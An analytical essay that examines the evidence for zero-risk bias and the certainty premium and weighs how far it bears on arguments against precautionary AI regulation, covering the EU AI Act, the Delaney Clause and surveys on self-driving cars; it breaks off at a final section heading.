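# Zero-risk bias and the dispute over demands for guaranteed AI safety

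## Zero-risk bias and the two studies behind it

People disagree about how much risk from artificial intelligence (AI) regulation should allow. Critics of strict rules say that precautionary laws, and demands that developers prove their systems safe before release, require a certainty that no technology can offer and sacrifice real benefits. Defenders reply that very strict standards are reasonable where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.

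Psychologists and economists use the term zero-risk bias for the preference for removing one part of a risk completely even when another option would reduce the total risk more. This looks much like the mistake the critics describe, though they seldom use the term. Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a focus on speculative concerns will hold the technology back. An engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, objects that rules based on speculative harms can obstruct the experiments through which people come to understand a risk. Neither argument depends on a finding from psychology, so the claim that strict AI rules express zero-risk bias is largely a reconstruction on the critics' behalf. Whether that reconstruction is fair depends partly on how strong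 the evidence for the bias is.

### Terms

Writers easily confuse zero-risk bias with certainty premiums and zero-risk demands. A certainty premium is the extra amount people pay for a risk reduction because it eliminates the risk. A zero-risk demand is a refusal to accept an activity unless no risk remains.

Suppose a household owns a heater that injures 8 in every 10,000 users a year and a ladder that injures 2 in 10,000. The owner can afford only one repair, either halving the heater's risk, which prevents 4 injuries per 10,000, or making the ladder perfectly safe, which prevents 2. An owner who picks the ladder because its risk goes to zero shows zero-risk bias. An owner who would pay $30 to cut the ladder's risk from 2 to 0, but only $10 to cut the heater's from 8 to 6, shows a certainty premium. That owner has not chosen a worse option over a better one, and may value not having to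 think about the ladder again. An owner who refuses to have a heater in the house while it carries any risk is making a zero-risk demand, which doesn't involve comparing reductions.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place, and official AI guidance mostly assumes there will be some. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, says that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. It also says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them, so both sides of the dispute can find support in it. The European Union's AI Act does not require zero risk either. Its rule on risk management for high-risk systems requires providers to reduce residual risk to a level "judged to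 be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as of July 2026).

The precautionary principle is the view that a government may restrict an activity before scientists have established that it causes harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The later Wingspread Declaration is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes it in a discussion of AI. Neither declaration requires the remaining risk to be zero. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats confusing the principle with "the search for zero risk" as a misunderstanding that needs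 correcting, and adds that zero risk is rarely found in reality.

### What shoppers in Greensboro would pay

The classic evidence for the certainty premium comes from a survey of shoppers, reported in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987). Professional interviewers recruited more than 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, all of whom had used an outdoor insecticide or a toilet bowl cleaner in the past year. The interviewer gave each person a fictitious new product of the same kind, with a professionally printed label, and described two injuries that misuse could cause. For insecticide in households without young children, the injuries were inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning. In households with a child under five, child poisoning replaced one of the adult injuries.

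The starting risk of each injury was 15 cases per 10,000 bottles. The insecticide cost $10 a bottle and the cleaner $2. Shoppers said how much more they would pay for versions that removed either risk alone, removed both, or cut both by 5 or 10 cases. The last question was about a version that raised both risks by 1 case. Shoppers who thought their purchase would also protect other households were told it would not and answered again, which kept altruism out of the figures.

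Households without young children would pay an average of $1.04 extra per bottle of insecticide to cut both risks from 15 to 10, $1.37 to cut them from 15 to 5, and $3.78 to eliminate them. The first reduction of 5 was therefore worth $1.04, the second about $0.33, and the last $2.41.

Standard economic theory predicts the drop between the first step and the middle one. A buyer who has already paid for some safety has less money left and is more likely to stay healthy and able to enjoy it, so each further step should be worth a little less than the one before. By that reasoning, the last step should have been worth less than $0.33, but it was worth about seven times that amount. The table gives the same calculation for all four combinations of product and household, and the share of shoppers who valued the last step more than the middle one.

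| Product and household | 15 to 10 | 10 to 5 | 5 to 0 | Valued last step above middle step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.33 | $2.41 | 65% |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 | 75% |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 | 59% |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 | 61% |

The rise at the end appears in every row, but its size varies. For the other three injury pairs, the last step was worth between $0.83 and $5.71, or roughly four to eleven times the middle step. The pattern is weaker when the last step is compared with the first. Among families with young children who used toilet bowl cleaner, the last step was worth $0.99, the same as the first.

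Elisabeth Schneider and colleagues, writing in Zeitschrift für Psychologie's *Applied Psychological Measurement* (2017), report that around 89 percent of the Greensboro shoppers were willing to pay a certainty premium, a much higher percentage than any in the table. The number seems to come from subtracting from 100 the "at most 11 percent" who were said to value the middle step above the last. The remainder includes shoppers who valued the two steps equally, between 19 and 31 percent depending on the injury pair. There is some case for including them, since theory predicts a decline and they showed none. But the share who put a higher price on reaching zero than on the middle step was 59 to 75 percent.

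Viscusi and colleagues were studying the certainty premium, not zero-risk bias, but their averages allow a rough check for the bias. Households without young children would pay $2.05 to remove inhalation poisoning from the insecticide, which means 15 fewer injuries per 10,000 bottles. They would pay only $1.37 to cut both poisonings by 10 each, which means 20 fewer. They would pay $1.85 to remove skin poisoning alone, so a difference in how bad the two injuries seemed cannot explain the gap. The toilet bowl cleaner results give much less support. The same group would pay $0.91 to remove either risk and $0.84 to cut both by 10, and with standard errors of five to seven cents, that difference is weak evidence. Separate prices are also a limited guide to what people would choose, because a shopper who saw both insecticides and their injury totals side by side might well have noticed that cutting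 both risks prevents more injuries.

Households would pay a premium to eliminate a particular risk, but no additional premium for a product that carried neither risk. For insecticide, they would pay $2.05 to remove one risk and $1.85 to remove the other. The total, $3.90, is slightly more than the $3.78 the same households would pay to remove both, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four groups. The finding therefore does not show that people value complete safety for its own sake.

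The payments were hypothetical, and Viscusi and colleagues state that they designed the study to test hypotheses about how people value risk, not to estimate how much the population would spend. The ranking of the dollar amounts therefore matters more than the amounts themselves.

The last question, about an increase in risk, produced the most lopsided answers in the survey. When the two risks each rose by 1, from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles, between 61.5 and 77.2 percent of shoppers, depending on the injury pair, refused the product at any discount. In pretests with a rise of 5, almost everyone refused. Among the minority who named a price for insecticide, households without young children wanted an average discount of $2.86 a bottle to accept one more case of each injury per 10,000 bottles. Similar households would pay $1.04 more a bottle to cut each risk by 5, which works out to about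 $0.21 for each reduction of 1.

The economists call this a reference risk effect, in which people judge a risk by its distance from the level they are used to and react far more strongly to a rise than to an equal fall. These shoppers already accepted some risk. They used products of this kind, and the survey told them that the existing version injured 15 in 10,000 in each of two ways. Most refused to trade at all when the figure rose to 16, which can look like a demand for zero risk. The difference between refusing added risk and demanding zero risk matters for any new technology, because all its risks add to those people already live with. Viscusi and colleagues thought the effect consistent with how both individuals and regulatory agencies respond to newly discovered hazards.

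### Two landfills and three cleanup plans

The study usually cited for zero-risk bias itself is a mail survey about toxic waste. *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) is mainly about who should pay for cleanup under Superfund, the US law on contaminated sites, and the question about zero risk was one item near the end. The questionnaire went to six groups with an interest in the policy. Replies came from 60 chief executives of oil and chemical companies (a 14.4 percent response rate), 57 economists (28.5 percent), 94 environmentalists (34.9 percent), 29 experts on hazardous waste policy (29 percent), 89 retired or semi-retired judges (44.5 percent) and 104 legislators (8.9 percent). Fewer than one in five questionnaires came back overall, and legislators' staff could answer for them. Baron and colleagues accept that none of the samples represents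 its group.

The item describes two cities with leaking landfills. The leaks will cause 8 cases of cancer a year in the larger city, which has 2 million people, and 4 in the smaller, which has 1 million. Money for cleanup is limited, and respondents rank three plans. In the version shown to half of them, complete cleanup of the smaller city's landfill left 6 cases in the larger city, and in the version shown to the other half, it left 7.

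| Plan | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both landfills partially | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely | 6 (Version 1) or 7 (Version 2) | 0 | 6 (Version 1) or 5 (Version 2) |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In Version 1 every plan prevents 6 cases, and 18 percent of respondents ranked complete cleanup first. Baron and colleagues counted these respondents as showing zero-risk bias, which they define as preferring complete cleanup even when it saves fewer lives. But in Version 1 complete cleanup saves as many lives as the other plans, so respondents could have used it as a tie-breaker without sacrificing any lives.

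Version 2 is the real test, because complete cleanup prevents only 5 cases there and anyone who cares solely about the total should rank it last. For this version, the study counted any ranking that did not put complete cleanup last as zero-risk bias, and 42 percent of respondents gave such a ranking. This does not show that the bias grew from Version 1, because the 18 percent reported there counted only respondents who ranked complete cleanup first. The share who ranked it first fell to 11 percent in Version 2, where choosing complete cleanup meant one more case of cancer a year.

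The 42 percent figure, which secondary accounts tend to repeat, is less impressive than it sounds. It is the share of respondents who did not rank complete cleanup last among the three plans. If everyone had ranked the plans at random, that share would have been about 67 percent. The actual respondents did a good deal better, and 58 percent correctly ranked complete cleanup, the least effective plan, last.

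Random answers cannot account for the whole result either. They would spread evenly over the three positions, but 11 percent of respondents ranked complete cleanup first and 31 percent ranked it second. Since only 11 percent ranked it first, at most about a third of respondents can have answered at random. Their answers could explain all of the first-place rankings and 11 percentage points of the second-place ones, or about half of the combined 42 percent. The remaining 20 percent or so apparently meant to rank complete cleanup above one of the two better plans and below the other.

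Those 20 percent may have been drawn to the zero, or they may have compared the plans city by city in percentages. In Version 2, complete cleanup cuts cases by 12.5 percent in the larger city and 100 percent in the smaller, an average of about 56 percent. The plan that concentrates on the larger city cuts them by 62.5 and 25 percent, an average of about 44. A person who (wrongly) averaged the percentages would prefer complete cleanup even if they didn't care about reaching zero. Because the item includes no plan that removes, say, 90 percent of the smaller city's cases, it cannot distinguish a preference for zero from a preference for large percentage reductions.

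The differences between groups are more informative. In both versions, legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and experts and economists least often. Baron and colleagues attributed this to professional training, which is plausible because many of the experts also had a background in economics or statistics. The bias could be a real preference that training weakens, but the pattern would fit almost as well if economists are just quicker to add up the cases.

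Other answers to the same questionnaire suggest that many motives can affect a ranking of this kind. One item asked whether a company should have to clean up its own waste, which was harmless to people, or spend the same money on a dangerous site left by a defunct firm. Fifty-one percent of respondents preferred that the company clean up its own waste. They too were giving up a health benefit, but their reason has more to do with responsibility than with zero risk. A further 17 percent said that a company should clean up harmless waste whatever the cost, although the authors point out that some of them may have been thinking of animals.

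The survey is therefore decent evidence that a minority of people who deal with hazardous waste will rank a complete fix above a more effective partial one, but poor evidence of how large that minority is or why they do so. Baron and colleagues were more careful about this than many who cite them. They wrote that nobody can determine the basis for an answer with a mail questionnaire, and they asked readers to treat conclusions about bias as tentative until more careful laboratory studies supported them.

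## When people pay extra for zero risk, and why

Whether policy should respect the certainty premium depends on why people pay it, since the premium reflects a real benefit if it buys peace of mind but is a mistake if people misjudge small numbers. Viscusi and colleagues proposed three causes: people want relief from worry, they overestimate small probabilities, and they give small probabilities too much weight even when they know what they are.

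### Relief from worry

A product with no risk spares its owner from thinking about the danger and waiting anxiously to see whether something goes wrong. Viscusi and colleagues regard paying to avoid this kind of anxiety as quite consistent with rational behaviour. A parent who buys an insecticide that cannot poison a child no longer has to wonder whether the shed is locked, as they still would if the risk were only cut by two-thirds.

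But they doubted that worry explained their own results. A shopper who removes the risk of one injury still has a dangerous bottle to worry about, so someone paying for complete peace of mind should offer more to remove both risks together than the sum of the separate prices, and the Greensboro shoppers did not. This is a good argument against general unease about risky products as the explanation, but a weaker one against dread of a particular injury, because a parent can stop dreading one injury while some risk of the other remains. Families with young children would pay $4.29 a bottle to eliminate child poisoning from the insecticide and $2.69 to eliminate inhalation poisoning.

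### Overestimating small risks

Viscusi and colleagues thought overestimating the risk was a more likely cause. People who overestimate a risk but accept that a product eliminates it will also overestimate how much the product reduces the risk.

Suppose a shopper assumes before the interview that insecticides injure 50 people per 10,000 bottles, and moves only halfway towards any figure the interviewer gives. When told the risk is 15, the shopper believes it is 32.5. When told 10, the shopper believes 30, and when told 5, 27.5. But the interviewer said that a version without inhalation poisoning "eliminates all chance" of it. If the shopper fully believes this, the last step, from 5 to zero, lowers the believed risk by 27.5, while each earlier step lowers it by 2.5.

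Someone who doubts the figures can reasonably move only halfway towards them. Viscusi and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier finding that people overestimate rare causes of death. People who start with little information and revise their beliefs only part of the way towards the truth will overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones without being irrational.

Believing the zero completely is harder to defend. A shopper who doubts the 5 has just as much reason to doubt the 0. If the shopper's belief moved only halfway towards 0, the believed risk would be 25, the last step would remove 2.5 injuries like the others, and the premium would disappear. On this account, people overvalue elimination because they trust a promise of zero more than they trust any other number.

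### Decision weights

The remaining explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight rather than by its probability. The weight is larger than the probability when the probability is small, but zero when the probability is zero. People therefore value eliminating a small risk more than its probability justifies. Unlike worry or incomplete information, this overweighting has no obvious rational defence, because the person knows the correct probability and gives it too much influence anyway.

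Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weights a formula. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where g measures how far the weights depart from the true probabilities. If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. They estimated g from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median for losses was 0.69.

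With that value, a risk of 15 per 10,000 has a weight of about 0.0111, roughly seven times its probability. The weight is 0.0084 at 10 per 10,000, 0.0052 at 5, and 0 at 0. Reducing the risk from 15 to 10 therefore removes about 0.0027 of weight, the equal step from 10 to 5 removes about 0.0032, and the last step from 5 to 0 removes about 0.0052. The table compares these steps with what the Greensboro shoppers would pay to reduce both injuries, with the value of the first step set at 1.

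| | 15 to 10 | 10 to 5 | 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the weights | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Insecticide, no young children | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Insecticide, young children | 1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, no young children | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, young children | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The formula's prediction for the last step falls well within the observed range, but its prediction for the middle step is wrong in every group. The formula implies that each step closer to zero should be worth more than the one before, yet only 13 to 18 percent of shoppers valued the middle step above the first.

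The formula still fails if we add the usual economic assumption that each further bit of safety is worth less. The value of removing a given amount of weight would have to fall to about a quarter to bring the middle step down from 1.2 to 0.3. Unless that value then rose again, the last step could be worth at most about half as much as the first, but every group valued it at least as much as the first. The distrustful shopper example fits better, because its last step is eleven times the size of the others and would still be large after a steep decline in value. But it is hard to see why the value would fall so steeply when the shopper has spent only about a dollar on the first step.

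A simpler possibility is that many shoppers paid once for a product they could think of as safer and again for one they could think of as safe. The middle step would not change how they thought of the product, because it was already safer and still not safe. The survey did not test this conjecture.

The formula was also tested under very different conditions. Tversky and Kahneman report a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but 15 per 10,000 is 0.0015, more than thirty times smaller than the lowest of these. Their students were also judging outcomes in money rather than poisonings. The formula shows that prospect theory can predict a certainty premium of about the right size, but not that the theory explains this one.

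### When the premium shrinks

The Japanese psychologist Kazuya Nakayachi ran a series of studies on when people pay extra for zero risk. In Nakayachi (1998), *An examination of zero-risk effect in willingness to pay for protective actions*, 144 undergraduates said how much they would pay for protective actions that would leave 800, 400 or 0 deaths. The amount they offered rose more between 400 deaths and none than between 800 and 400, although each step saves 400 lives. The effect appeared whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, so it does not depend on the emotional force of a question about deaths.

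Whether people pay extra for zero risk depends on how they get to zero. Nakayachi (1999), in *The effects of the process of risk reduction*, asked people what they would pay to save lives in a hypothetical earthquake. When a single action could bring the losses to zero, they valued that result more highly than an equal reduction that left some losses. When each reduction had to be taken and paid for separately, the effect disappeared and people valued the first action most. The shoppers in Greensboro were in the single-action situation, because each priced one bottle that was already completely safe. A safety agency is more often in the second situation, paying for one measure and then deciding whether the next is worth the money.

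Nakayachi (2000), in *Do People Actually Pursue Risk Elimination in Environmental Risk Management?*, measured what people would pay to reduce the cancer risk from dioxin, a toxic pollutant much discussed in Japan at the time. The risk fell in steps, and each step cost more than the last. People valued the final step, which removed the risk entirely, more than either of the two steps before it, but barely half as much as the first. Values dipped and recovered in Greensboro too, but the recovery was much larger, and the final step was worth at least as much as the first. So the people in Nakayachi's study put some extra value on zero risk, but if the first step had been only just worth its price, they would have stopped well before reaching zero. Nakayachi concluded that the public will not always pursue perfect safety at great expense. Nakayachi (2004), in *An Approach to Social Assurance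 for Human Security*, used similar evidence against risk experts who blame public anxiety on an irrational pursuit of a zero-risk society.

In two studies reported in *How Do People Evaluate Risk Reduction* (Nakayachi, 1998), participants who were told that zero risk was impossible were willing to pay less for the same risk reduction than those who were told it was possible. Trust in the agency managing the risk did not differ between the groups. Nakayachi suggests that agencies could therefore be honest about residual risk without losing public trust, and might avoid some excessive spending as a result. The evidence on payment is stronger than the evidence on trust, because a study can fail to find a difference in trust if it is too small to detect one. It is also easier to tell participants in an experiment that zero risk is impossible than to tell people who live near a chemical plant.

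How strongly people want zero risk seems to vary with the hazard. For Nakayachi (2002), *Classification of the desire for zero risk attainment*, residents of two Japanese prefectures rated how strongly they wanted there to be no deaths from each of 61 hazards, on a scale from 1 to 7. The desire was strongest for nuclear technology, medical treatment, school bullying and handguns, and relatively weak for voluntary activities, interpersonal conflicts and natural disasters. Earthquakes and floods can kill many people, so the ratings probably reflect more than the number of deaths. One difference is that an institution can usually be held responsible for a reactor, a hospital or a school. But the ratings don't measure willingness to pay, and someone who strongly wishes that nobody would die in hospital may still refuse to pay to remove the last small risk.

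### Choosing between plans

Schneider and colleagues ran four studies comparing several ways of testing for zero-risk bias. They found it in both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, whether people had to pick an option or could divide resources freely. Its frequency varied a good deal, and it was more common in abstract tasks than in concrete ones. People seemed to consider eliminating a risk appropriate when the risks were attached to lottery urns in a gambling task, but less so when they were risks to people in a health scenario, where considerations such as fairness influenced the choice.

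Participants who chose the zero-risk option in one task were also no more likely than others to choose it in another. This suggests that zero-risk bias is not a stable trait, so it is risky to explain someone's position on a policy by saying they are the kind of person who wants zero risk.

Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2018), in *Behavioral Public HR*, gave nursing staff at a public health authority in northern Italy a version of the 1993 landfill question. Without vaccine, an infectious disease would kill 8,000 people in one developing country and 4,000 in another, and there was not enough vaccine for everyone. One plan would halve both death tolls. The other would prevent all 4,000 deaths in the second country but only 1,000 in the first, saving 5,000 lives in total instead of 6,000. Of the 495 people who answered the question, 142 (29 percent) chose the plan that eliminated deaths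 in one country. The full survey had 602 respondents, 34 percent of those invited.

Cantarelli and colleagues compared this figure with an expected value of zero and found the difference highly significant. That test is very easy to pass, because any careless error counts as evidence of bias. If 58 percent of respondents had picked a plan at random and everyone else had chosen correctly, the result would have been the same 29 percent. The other six experiments in the survey randomly assigned respondents to different versions, but this one had only one version. A second group could have chosen between the better plan and one that also saved 5,000 lives but left some deaths in both countries. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 142 chose their plan because it reduced deaths to zero in one country.

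Some of those who chose the zero may not have thought hard about the totals. Of the respondents who chose the plan that saved more lives, 58 percent scored above the median on a questionnaire about wanting to help others through their work, compared with 44 percent of those who chose the zero. People who care more about helping others may compare the totals more carefully, but the result fits equally well if they valued the two countries differently from other respondents.

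The wording of the question and the order of the options can also matter, at least for an AI model. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. On the version of the 1993 task in which complete cleanup prevents fewer cases, all 500 of Jev's responses ranked one of the better plans first, and 97.6 percent ranked complete cleanup last, compared with 58 percent of the people in the original survey. On a reworded task with two equally costly options, 17.4 percent of 500 responses chose the zero-risk one, but the share was 0.4 percent when that option was listed first and 34.4 percent when it was listed second. A real preference for zero risk should not depend so much on the order, and the near-perfect result on the original task may partly reflect how well known that task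 is. These results cover only one model and are not direct evidence of how people choose.

### Self-driving cars

Research on self-driving cars is more relevant to the dispute over AI rules because it measures how much safety people would require from an AI product. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a ride service would have to be before they would use it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver.

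Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. Waiting looks like the kind of sacrifice that critics of strict AI rules have in mind, but Shariff and colleagues do not attribute it to zero-risk bias and give two other explanations.

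One reason people demand so much safety from self-driving cars is that they overrate their own driving. The median respondent in the first study thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. In the second study, with 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. People who rated themselves more highly also wanted the car to be safer. This was a sensible demand based on a mistaken belief about their own driving, since a driver who really is much safer than average would be worse off in a car that is only slightly safer than average.

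The other explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. In the third study, the 1,925 respondents required, on average, that a self-driving car be safer than 79 percent of drivers and that a human driver be safer than 68 percent. Because they also set a high standard for human drivers, much of the strictness has nothing to do with AI.

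The third study also tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would make them less demanding. Half the respondents read that people tend to think they are better than average, and their ratings of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then required less of a human driver, but not significantly less of a self-driving car. Overconfidence may therefore contribute little to the demands people make of the cars, even though the two are correlated. The remaining explanation is algorithm aversion, but that term mostly describes the gap between the two standards without explaining it.

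These studies were not designed to detect a certainty premium. Participants did not put a price on successive reductions in risk, so their answers cannot show whether they valued the last step to zero more than the others. The average requirement of the 79th percentile is strict but far from a demand for zero risk. In the second study, the top answer was "Only if it were 100% safe", while the rest of the scale compared the car with other drivers. Someone who wanted a car safer than every human driver therefore had no clear way to say so without asking for perfection. The answers were also hypothetical, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people who are nervous about the cars often become comfortable soon after getting into one.

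Shariff and colleagues also discuss betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to provide protection. In a 2003 study by Koehler and Gershoff, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. They accepted a higher total chance of failure to eliminate one kind of failure, which is very close to zero-risk bias. But they may also have thought that being harmed by a vaccine is much worse than being left unprotected. With a 0.01 percent chance of harm, it would have to be about a hundred times worse to justify their choice.

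## The case against demanding guaranteed AI safety

The case against demanding guaranteed safety starts from the fact that no useful technology can be made free of risk. Each further reduction in risk tends to take more resources than the one before. While a regulator waits for more safety, people go without the technology's benefits and stay exposed to dangers it could have reduced. At some point, a rule that requires zero risk will therefore do more harm than it prevents.

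These steps come from different writers. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers of large language models cannot identify every harm in advance because users can adapt the models to a huge range of applications. Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the argument about rising costs in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a book on health and environmental rules. Castro and McLaughlin make the argument about lost benefits, citing research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them. None of these writers rests the argument on zero-risk bias. The bias might help explain why people demand zero risk, but whether the demand is a mistake depends on its costs and benefits.

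The claim about rising costs is the weakest of the three. A regulator who starts with the cheapest measures is left with more expensive ones, but a new technique can suddenly make those cheap too.

### Superfund and the Delaney Clause

Breyer called the problem "the last 10 percent". One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, from a case in his own court. Most of the cleanup was finished, but one company was still fighting over whether to spend another $9.3 million on burning slightly contaminated soil. Children could already have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days a year, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

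The spending isn't a clear case of zero-risk bias, although it looks wasteful. Burning the soil would not have removed all the risk, and the company might not have spent the $9.3 million on reducing a larger one. Superfund law doesn't require zero risk either. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prefer permanent treatment of waste but also to choose cost-effective remedies, and the agency generally accepts lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

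The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, comes close to a zero-risk rule. It bans any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose, and it used to cover many pesticide residues in processed food. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council called the result a paradox. The clause kept out new pesticides that carried a tiny cancer risk, while older and more dangerous ones stayed on the market because the EPA had approved them under looser standards. The committee recommended a single standard of negligible risk for old and new pesticides, which would have reduced the total risk by more. The law fits the pattern of zero-risk bias, but this doesn't show that the legislators of 1958 were biased, because they could not have known how small a residue later instruments would detect.

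In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not make exceptions to the Delaney Clause for negligible risks. Four years later, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result." The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration cited it when banning Red No. 3, a food dye that causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency says does not occur in humans.

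### Weak and strong precaution

Critics of AI rules mostly attack the precautionary principle, but it has several forms, and an objection to one may not apply to another. The Rio Declaration is a weak form because it is limited to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration is a strong one because it shifts the burden of proof and doesn't mention cost. The only form close to a zero-risk demand comes from some environmental campaigners, who have gone further and asked governments to block a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

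The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. A ban on self-driving cars, for example, leaves people exposed to crashes that the cars might have prevented, so its supporters would have to prove the ban harmless too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Loss aversion is close to the reference risk effect found in Greensboro, which may explain resistance to new technology better than zero-risk bias does.

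Sunstein's objection defeats the strong form of the precautionary principle as a universal rule, but not every rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) gives the example of drug approval, where the manufacturer must show that a drug meets an acceptable standard of safety. Regulators routinely approve new drugs because the law specifies which products need evidence and how much is enough. A similar rule for AI would not forbid every option, though its supporters would have to explain why AI needs it and other software doesn't.

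The weak form avoids the objection because it allows a comparison of costs. A regulator can make two kinds of error: allowing a harmful system or blocking a safe one. Let p be the probability that the system is harmful, A the loss from wrongly allowing it, and B the loss from wrongly blocking it. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

pA > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (A + B).

If wrongly allowing the system and wrongly blocking it would be equally bad, the regulator should block it only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If wrongly allowing it would be 99 times as bad, the regulator should block it whenever the probability of harm is above 1 percent. An unbiased regulator could therefore block a system that is 98 percent likely to be safe. But the threshold falls to zero only if wrongly allowing the system would be infinitely bad, and someone who treats a harm as infinitely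 bad runs into Sunstein's problem again if blocking the system also carries some chance of that harm. The threshold also depends on the restriction. A short delay usually does less damage than a ban, so a lower probability of harm is enough to justify it.

Castro and McLaughlin would replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technology by default and regulate case by case. They sort the policies they oppose by whether they treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, to allow unless proven safe, or to allow without strict regulation. Their examples include a 2018 Minnesota bill to ban self-driving cars until proven safe. Another example, a taxi group's call for New York to ban the cars for 50 years, has little to do with safety because the group was worried about jobs.

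They also concede that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because an error can be catastrophic. Their disagreement with supporters of strict AI rules is therefore largely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which means it is about p and A in the inequality above. Their report is dated on that question. They wrote it in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models were widely used, and they dismissed the danger partly by quoting a robotics executive who compared it to accidentally building a space station out of Lego.

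The 2024 AEI post takes the possibility of catastrophe more seriously. It argues that when nobody knows the probabilities, regulators should compare the worst case of releasing a system with the worst case of not releasing it, including the benefits people would lose. It says they should block a release when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. The post criticises the EU AI Act for banning some uses, such as inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, regardless of the trade-offs. The ban on inferring emotions is stricter than a risk threshold, but it has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and its supporters may object to the practice itself rather than to a risk.

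The other AEI paper recommends regulating specific applications instead of applying general rules to language models. This works well for harms that belong to one application, such as a wrong diagnosis. But if nobody can list a model's harms in advance, as the post argues, regulators can't be sure of assigning each one to the right application.

### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable, because a developer can always take one more measure and needs to know where to stop. The wording came from EU rules on medical devices, but the proposal left out a definition in those rules under which reducing a risk should not worsen the balance of benefits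 and risks.

Medical device regulation also provides some evidence of how a very strict standard works in practice. After the Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without regard to cost, the bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when a product was safe enough to sell. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that such a rule encourages companies to hide their reasoning, which makes it harder for others to judge whether they stopped reducing risks at the right point.

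They preferred the European Parliament's version, in which developers would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and the remaining risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act is a compromise. Article 9 adopts "technically feasible" but drops "reasonably" from the test of acceptability. It also limits the duty to risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and calls for an "appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements. The Act therefore leaves room to consider cost, but doesn't specify how much weight it should have.

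Even the Commission's draft allowed some residual risk. The dispute was over when a developer may stop reducing risk, so it is a better example of rising costs than of zero-risk bias.

### An AI system that misses cancers

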